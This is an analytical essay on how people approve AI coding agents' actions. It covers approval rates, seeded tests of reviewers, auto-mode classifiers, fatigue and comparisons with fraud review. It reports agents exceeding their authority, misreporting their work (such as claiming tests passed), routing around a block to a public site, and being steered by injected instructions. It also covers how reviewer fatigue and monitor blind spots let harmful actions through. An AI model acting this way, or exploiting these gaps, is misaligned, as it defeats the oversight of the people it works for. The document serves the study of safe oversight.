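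Tests can also lapse. U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests after repeated bad results. Berrick (2004) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that US airports switched off threat image projection right after the September 11, 2001 attacks, for fear that screeners would mistake the fake images for real threats and cause delays and panic. TSA began switching it back on only in October 2003. A later GAO report, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that results from some airports were missing in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

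Scores become harder to trust when a job depends on them. Grover (2016) reports in *Aviation Security* that a US screener with a low monthly score on projected images can be sent for retraining. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners by score. Facebook's contract with the outsourcing firm Cognizant set a 98% accuracy target, according to Outsource Accelerator. Moderators quoted in HeraldNet's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota.

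Suppose a company set each moderator a 98% accuracy target and checked 50 of their decisions. A moderator who is right 98% of the time would still have a 26% chance of making two or more mistakes and missing the target. Each mistake would lower the score by two points, so if pay depended on the score, moderators would have good reason to dispute borderline verdicts. Auditors might then mark leniently to avoid arguments, which would raise scores without improving the work.

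### What approval logs leave out

A log of permission prompts can record every command, the user's answer, how long the user took to answer and every new allow-rule. It doesn't record which commands were harmful. Incident reports add only the approved harmful commands that someone noticed. The prediction is that an approval step without seeded tests will have an unknown catch rate, whatever its logs contain.

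Re-reviewing old approvals is unlikely to fill the gap. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day will take about 300 days to see 30 harmful ones. If 3% of the prompts are seeded tests, the developer will see 30 test commands in ten days. The software would have to block each test command from running, even if the user approves it. The next section describes a seeded test of 1,053 people, which provided data that ordinary logs can't.

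The prediction would be wrong if logs were a good substitute for tests. To find out, a company could insert harmful commands among many users' prompts and see whether approval rates, reading times or allow-rules predict who catches them. If the same pattern held for new users and new kinds of command, the company could estimate catch rates from its logs alone. Reading time seems the most promising measure, since someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. But a user who spends ten seconds on a prompt may still not understand it, so companies will probably find logs more useful for identifying careless users than for estimating how much careful ones miss.

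## What people do when asked to approve agent actions

The most detailed data on how people answer permission prompts comes from Anthropic. Claude Code users approve nearly all of their prompts, and paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among theirs. Smaller studies by other researchers help show how far these results apply to other people and tools.

### Approvals, plans and allow-rules in Claude Code

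In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Better models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Two other changes should have lowered the approval rate. Allow-rules were spreading, and users tired of approving everything could switch to auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced in March as an optional preview. Neither the March nor the August account explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so part of the rise may reflect a different way of counting.

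Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, according to Anthropic. That is 13 times the rate at which they reject commands, but the gap isn't a measure of how much more careful they are with plans, because the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and many rejections are probably ordinary requests for changes. The figure still shows that users remain willing to reject what an agent proposes.

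The main difference may be what people object to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is easy to see in a plan but usually not in a single command.

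Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in the terminal had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run by a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares of the people who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

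Some users avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran a seeded test to find out how many dangerous commands people miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

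Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reported how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table is derived from those counts.

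| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

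The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one late in a session.

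With catch rates this low, few prompts are worth the interruption. At the 60% catch rate assumed in the earlier example, a prompt was worth showing if a harmful command would do more than about $417 of damage. At 13.6%, the threshold is about $1,840, and at 5% it is $5,000.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to know that a folder holds the only copy of something. Both differences would raise the catch rate in real work.

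The test was probably easier than real work in other ways too. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible next steps. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development on their own computer, but the agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those.

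Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it arranged the experiment and published it to support a change in the product's default settings. The experiment could have favoured the classifier if the commands resembled the ones it was built to block. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases. In that test, in March, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped during work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been between 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since improved the classifier.

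The published results also leave out how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands. The omission is unlikely to matter much for the classifier, because it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees in the March tests.

These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would do on a production database. But the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and having a stake in the code seems unlikely to make up that whole difference.

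### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

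Users choose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each command by hand when working on live infrastructure. Serious accidents are more likely in that kind of work, no matter who reviews the commands.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions flagged for serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Without the flagging rates, the comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

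### What developers say about their own habits

When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not noticeably more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code also can't make up for approving actions carelessly, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

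Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

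In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. One interviewee found constant checking unappealing because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

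Surveys like these probably understate carelessness, because people don't always notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 12 people who often didn't notice their own lapses in overseeing an AI agent. Neither survey used a representative sample, so the differences between groups are more informative than the exact percentages.

### An experiment where people did better

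People outside the software industry caught far more in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

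One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and about 6% of the 11 necessary ones. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, although they spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The conditions were much easier. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the queue, there were only 18 prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Answering prompts was also the whole task, while a developer answers them in the middle of other work. The unrequested actions varied widely in seriousness. In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

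In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten actions to the user. This raised the share of unrequested actions in the queue from 39% to 70%. People in this group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds, but blocked only 54% of the unrequested actions. Filtering out harmless actions therefore saved effort without making people more accurate, at least when unrequested actions were already common.

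The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for ten. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Their rules and answers together blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions.

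It isn't clear why they approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited some people only for the rule-writing group, and those people's rules determined which prompts they saw.

### Reports of damaged files

Public incident reports can show what happens when an agent damages something that matters, which experiments can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is slang for letting an agent run without approval.) Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

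Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31 cases, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Some reports involved both automatic approval and an unclear prompt.

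Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't give a rate of harm because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. They also leave out damage that nobody noticed or reported, and may include few of the harmful actions that users refused. The 105 cases therefore can't show how often review works, but many of the failures happened because the user had removed the review step. An experiment that tests only how people answer prompts would miss those failures.

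### How well automated reviewers do

OpenAI's figures give a real example of a high approval rate alongside a high catch rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the company's internal use with 10,000 actions by the coding agent Codex. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and a reviewing model judged the other 720, approving 713. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

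That reviewer approved 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code users, but in OpenAI's tests it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The concern about Claude Code users' reviewing is therefore the 13.6% catch rate in the experiment, not how often they approve.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes that a careful person might not. Anthropic studied the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, the classifier might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so they should have an advantage in this judgement. Outside researchers have tested the same weakness with AmPermBench, described in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which gave auto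 mode 128 requests with deliberately unclear limits. According to Yan, automated permission systems let through some actions that should have needed approval.

Neither people nor models can tell from a command's text what the programs it launches will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated approval systems on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command launched a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Six were existing systems, including auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier. With these six, between 35% and 94% of the tasks ended in harm.

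The seventh was their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm. It blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

### Changes to the defaults

Anthropic has continued to move users away from manual approval since it made auto mode the default in August. On October 22 it announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week on several subscription plans. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can now include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

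A recent change, by contrast, makes Manual mode the default for scripts and other programs that run Claude Code with no person present. Because nobody is there to answer, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged approval in advance. Anthropic also still advises users not to replace review of sensitive operations with auto mode.

These changes will make future approval rates hard to compare with the 97% figure, because a larger share of Manual mode users will have chosen it, and they may be more careful than the average user was in August.

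### How the predictions fared

The prediction that people would remove approval prompts with little regard for risk has mostly held. Many Claude Code users have let it run any code in certain programming languages without asking, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had done the same for Python. One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself with every check turned off.

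The evidence on whether people ignore risk is mixed. Most respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful with destructive requests, and the Gusto engineer returns to manual checks for production work. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. People may also break their own limits by accident. For example, a user who would never knowingly let an agent delete files without asking may have permitted it by allowing every Python command.

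Two parts of the prediction remain untested. Nobody appears to have measured whether the number of prompts per person stays level as agents do more work, or how many of the actions that users have just exempted from review are harmful.

The prediction that developers would rush their answers as they ran more agents is also untested, though indirect evidence fits it. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once, all in auto mode. Using auto mode is one of the predicted responses to overload, but one satisfied customer in the vendor's own publicity is weak support.

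Approval rates for individual actions in Claude Code have settled close to 100%, as predicted. In Yan's experiment, the group that reviewed everything approved only about 73% of all actions, but this doesn't contradict the prediction because so many of the actions were unrequested. It is still unknown whether each person's approval rate rises with experience, since the increase from 93% to 97% is for all users combined.

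Experience may change how people supervise agents as well as how often they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have switched from answering prompts to watching the work, which an approval rate can't measure.

The prediction about fatigue has the best support of any, because the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. The mammogram readers' catch rate, by contrast, held steady through a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If fast clickers answered more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, the group that saw it late would have contained more careless testers from the start.

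The experiment also can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of harmful prompts being rare. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts is tired of them and has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A follow-up study could test whether a break restores attention, which would matter to anyone who works with an agent all day.

Nobody seems to have run the proposed test of whether an agent's own explanation helps people judge its commands, but experiments with automated reviewers support both halves of the prediction. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on cases of overstepping. By contrast, Wu, Chen and colleagues found that reports of what a command had done reduced both harm and wrongful blocking.

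People may respond differently from models. The nearest evidence is a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Seeing concrete changes may encourage people to check actions closely, or careful people may do both.

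## Where agent approval differs from fraud and moderation review

A shop eventually finds out about many of the fraudulent orders it approved, but people may never agree on whether an agent's command was too risky to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the two as different problems for this reason. A company reviewing bank fraud can measure both the reviewer and the model against the truth and use whichever predicts better. The risk of an agent's action is partly a matter of judgement, so there is no single truth to measure reviewers or models against.

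Turan collected 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge, and had a language model rate each one three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three roles agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The cautious reviewer rated 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Turan designed the roles to differ in their tolerance for risk, so the results don't measure how much real developers would disagree.

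The objection is right about borderline actions, but it overstates how clear the outcomes are in fraud review. Reviewers never learn whether the orders they refused were fraudulent, and some chargebacks come from customers who received their goods. Moderation is as ambiguous as agent approval, because a platform can check a decision only against another opinion. Turan puts borderline moderation calls in the same group as agent actions.

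Some agent actions are also clearly right or wrong to approve. Anthropic used plainly dangerous commands in its experiment, so it could compare people with a classifier, as Turan recommends for fraud. Coding may be easier to check than other agent work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can verify code and that its errors surface quickly, while checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

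People may also agree more when the question is narrower. Yan had three people label 120 tools by what each could do and how sensitive its data was, and their agreement scores were 0.88 and 0.89. Labelling tools is easier than judging actions, but these scores suggest that two developers could agree on what a command does and still disagree on whether it is too risky.

Fraud review therefore can't be used to predict a single catch rate for borderline agent actions. It can still help predict the effects of workload and repetition, because users can run out of time or stop reading prompts whether or not people agree on which actions should be approved.

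### Harmful actions are probably rarer

About 15% of the orders that the merchant's analysts reviewed were fraudulent. Serious damage by coding agents seems far less common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,870 sessions, and 1,361 caused damage that was easy to reverse. These damage counts are rough, because a language model graded the severity and matched human experts only 64% of the time. They also leave out damage that nobody mentioned to the agent.

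OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents also suggests that serious problems are rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations among tens of millions of runs raised a moderate-severity alert, and that many of those were deliberate tests. No conversation outside the tests reached the highest severity level. That level covers behaviour such as scheming, so these figures are weaker evidence about ordinary accidents.

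Agents overstep their instructions more often than they do damage. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models through 286 tasks, and the models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Most of the tasks put the agent under some pressure to overstep, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

Because dangerous agent actions are rare, the people approving them should catch a smaller share than fraud analysts catch of fraud. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which about 34% of the commands were threats and players missed roughly a third of them. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and 86% of them missed it. The players also knew they were looking for threats, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

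### Losses can be permanent and very large

A shop that approves a fraudulent $100 order loses roughly $100 plus fees, and the bank can refund the cardholder. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, a refund may not repair the damage.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Many of those, such as sending an email to a customer, would usually be harmless. Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, five of which affected systems outside the project. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation.

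Larger losses make a prompt more valuable without making the user better at answering it. When large losses are rare, users can also underestimate what a prompt is worth. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful commands cost $100 to repair and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,100, well above the $1,840 at which a prompt paid for itself in the earlier example with a 13.6% catch rate. But a user who has experienced 50 harmful commands has about a 60% chance of having seen only $100 losses, and could sensibly conclude that prompts aren't worth the trouble.

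Fraud teams see losses every week and can correct a bad threshold. A developer who approves agent actions may get no warning before a serious mistake, which makes it more likely that users will loosen their rules too far.

### The approver wants the task finished

A fraud analyst usually has no personal interest in whether a stranger's order goes through. An agent's user has a goal and must also check the agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this dual role makes reliable oversight difficult. The user has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and foresee its consequences, but every refusal delays their work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

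The conflict should lower the catch rate, but it's unclear by how much. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, yet they missed most of the dangerous commands, so people can review badly without any stake in the task. Separate review teams can also have conflicts. Meta, for example, put a revenue limit on the staff who vetted advertisers. And a developer who approves a harmful command often has to clean up afterwards, which is a reason to be careful.

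Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could affect future agents. If an AI developer counts approvals as successes in training, a tired user's approval rewards whatever the agent did to get it. Agents could then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis, but Microsoft's fraud models have a similar weakness because they learn from reviewers' refusals. Chargebacks can correct some of Microsoft's mistaken order approvals, but a bad approval of an agent's action may go unnoticed.

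### The approver knows what they asked for

Having an independent colleague approve the agent's actions would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also lose the user's biggest advantage as a reviewer, which is knowing what they asked for. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had a similar advantage because they knew what the caller had said. A fraud analyst, by contrast, has to guess whether the cardholder placed the order.

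That knowledge should raise the catch rate when an agent misunderstands its task. Participants in Yan's experiment knew what the assistant was supposed to do, and the group that reviewed every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. However, the "user" was a program that refused every proposal outside the instructions, and a busy person can't be expected to do the same. The agents also decided for themselves whether to ask, so the ones that asked may already have been more cautious.

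Users often apply this knowledge by watching the work instead of answering prompts. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 1,504 episodes had a visible fix. Of those fixes, 91% came after the developer objected, and only 3% came from the agent correcting itself. The study found episodes by looking for objections, so it would have missed many problems that agents fixed on their own.

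Knowing the goal helps less when a command, like `python3 setup.py`, doesn't show what it will do.

### Harm can build up over several steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. Nothing looks wrong in the approval prompt, because the recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary.

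Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
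| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the catch rate and the false refusal rate grew from 37 percentage points with the short description to 55 with the full log. It was 62 points with the summary, but the increase from 55 could be due to chance. The summary also didn't help with harm that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format.

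The two simpler prompts left out the user's original limits. A real user would have written those limits and might remember them, so some of the benefit may have come from the reminder. The catch rates are also probably much higher than they would be in ordinary work, because unsafe requests made up half the queue.

These results partly support the earlier prediction that facts from a separate program would help reviewers more than an agent's own account. The log and summary followed a design in which a monitor records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's description. But Hossain and colleagues didn't compare them with the agent's own explanation.

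Fraud teams also deal with harm that no single item reveals, such as one merchant's disputes spread across several accounts. Their analysts can usually see a customer's history, and software such as Microsoft's links related accounts. When a permission prompt shows only the next command, approvers should catch a smaller share of this harm than fraud analysts do. Long tasks make this worse because, as Reid and colleagues write, an early error in a long plan compounds over every later step. The fortieth command may look reasonable to the approver even though the plan went wrong at the third.

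### A refused agent can try another way

A shop that wrongly refuses an order may lose the sale, but an agent whose action is wrongly refused can often finish the job another way. Anthropic says a mistaken block in auto mode results in a single retry, because Claude usually finds an alternative.

Users should therefore refuse more readily than fraud analysts do. The example shop should refuse an order when the chance of fraud is above about 17%, by the earlier formula for deciding without further review, M / (L + M). If a wrong refusal costs a developer 50 cents and a harmful command costs $100, the developer should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 0.5%. A developer who finds a command slightly odd should usually say no and ask for another approach.

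When one approach fails or is blocked, an agent may try a worse one. According to Anthropic, after an upload to one of its internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a user catches 60% of harmful commands and an agent tries three harmful routes in turn, the chance of stopping all three is about 22%, assuming the user's mistakes are independent. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path after a block and not to work around it, so most retries should be less dangerous than those in this example.

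Agents can also argue for the actions they propose, and their accounts are not always accurate. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests had passed. The auto mode classifier doesn't see Claude's messages, so a persuasive argument in them can't affect its decision, but it could persuade a person reading the conversation.

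### The case for keeping a person who misses most bad actions

**Accountability** is one reason to keep human approval even when it catches few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that, in professional settings, people may have to answer for what their agents do. A record of approvals shows who allowed each action. But blaming someone for a mistake they had little chance of spotting is unfair and wouldn't prevent the next one. When U.S. Bank missed suspicious activity, FinCEN penalised the bank for capping its alerts and employing too few investigators. By the same reasoning, a company that gives an employee hundreds of prompts a day should share responsibility for what gets through. A company can make somebody responsible for an agent without requiring a prompt for every action.

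**Consent** is a stronger reason because it matters even when nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes some without asking. They turn out to be promotions, so she loses nothing important, but the agent made a decision that was hers. In matched tests, agents overstepped about as often when it would cause no direct harm (20.8% of runs) as when it would (17.9%). A reviewer that looks only for damage would miss the harmless cases.

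An approval is meaningful consent only if the user understands what they are approving. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved between a quarter and a third of the requests that broke the original limits, even with those limits on screen. Feeling in control is not enough either. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, but the group that wrote its own rules let through the most unrequested actions.

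Consent can also become outdated. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes permissions that users give for one purpose and that gradually extend to others. A saved allow-rule in Claude Code can do this, because it applies to every later session in the project even if the user was thinking of only one task when saving it.

**Legal duty** may settle the matter for some organisations. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's output, watch for automation bias, and override or reverse its actions. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which probably excludes most everyday coding agents. Where they do apply, a prompt that people approve without reading would be a poor way to meet them. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this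 at each decision.

A person would also be worth keeping for detection if they caught bad actions that software misses, even if they missed most bad actions overall. Anthropic's experiment gives little support for this, since the testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed. But the commands were dangerous whatever the task, so the experiment removed the user's main advantage. In real work, the user is the best person to notice when the classifier has assumed consent they never gave.

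A fairer test would take place in developers' own projects and use actions that are dangerous only because the developer didn't ask for them, like deleting the shared branches in Anthropic's example. Human approval would be worth keeping as a second check if developers caught many of the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. Otherwise, the case for it would depend on accountability, consent and the law.

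## Designing an approval step around limited attention

People who approve an agent's actions can think carefully about only a limited number of them in a day. A designer can treat that number as a fixed limit and consider what each review achieves. When an agent prompts for approval of every command, reviewers spend most of their attention on harmless requests and have little left for a dangerous one.

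### What happens when a reviewer tires

A simulation by Turan shows how sending a person more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan labelled the 125 agent actions by hand and rated 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C, then gets worse with each further review. At the nth review, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

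max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C at 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 75th review and is a fifth from the 90th onward.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
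| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The actions that get through include those the software approved and those the reviewer missed.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only what follows if reviewers tire in this way. The assumption that reviewers start out perfect is also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

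The curve shows how asking for approval of a harmless action can reduce safety. With C at 50, reviewing 90 actions is worth about 74 perfect reviews, and reviewing another 35 adds only seven. An extra action at the front of a long queue gets a perfect review but lowers the quality of 40 later reviews by 0.02 each, a total loss of 0.8 of a perfect review. Adding it makes the agent less safe if it is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the actions whose reviews it weakens.

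An attacker can exploit the same fatigue. Turan simulated a malicious action hidden behind routine ones, with C at 25. When software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack that followed 50 routine actions had a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until it followed about 100 routine actions. But the simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, which becomes less likely as the threshold for review rises.

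### Choosing who reviews what

Fraud teams have to divide cases among analysts who can each review only a limited number. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called DeCCaF. It learns from the details of each past case, the true outcome, the cost of a mistake and one analyst's decision. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly.

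Both models give more weight to expensive mistakes. For each batch of cases, a program then looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions. Each case goes to either the software or one analyst, and each analyst has a quota. Without quotas, the program would send every case to an analyst who was better than everyone else.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine analysts and a classifier shared the applications that software had flagged. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost 1 and a wrong refusal about 0.06, the results were:

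| Method | Cost per 100 flagged applications |
|---|---|
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |
| Another learned method | 3.63 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Refuse everything | 4.79 |

DeCCaF clearly beat the other learned method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment.

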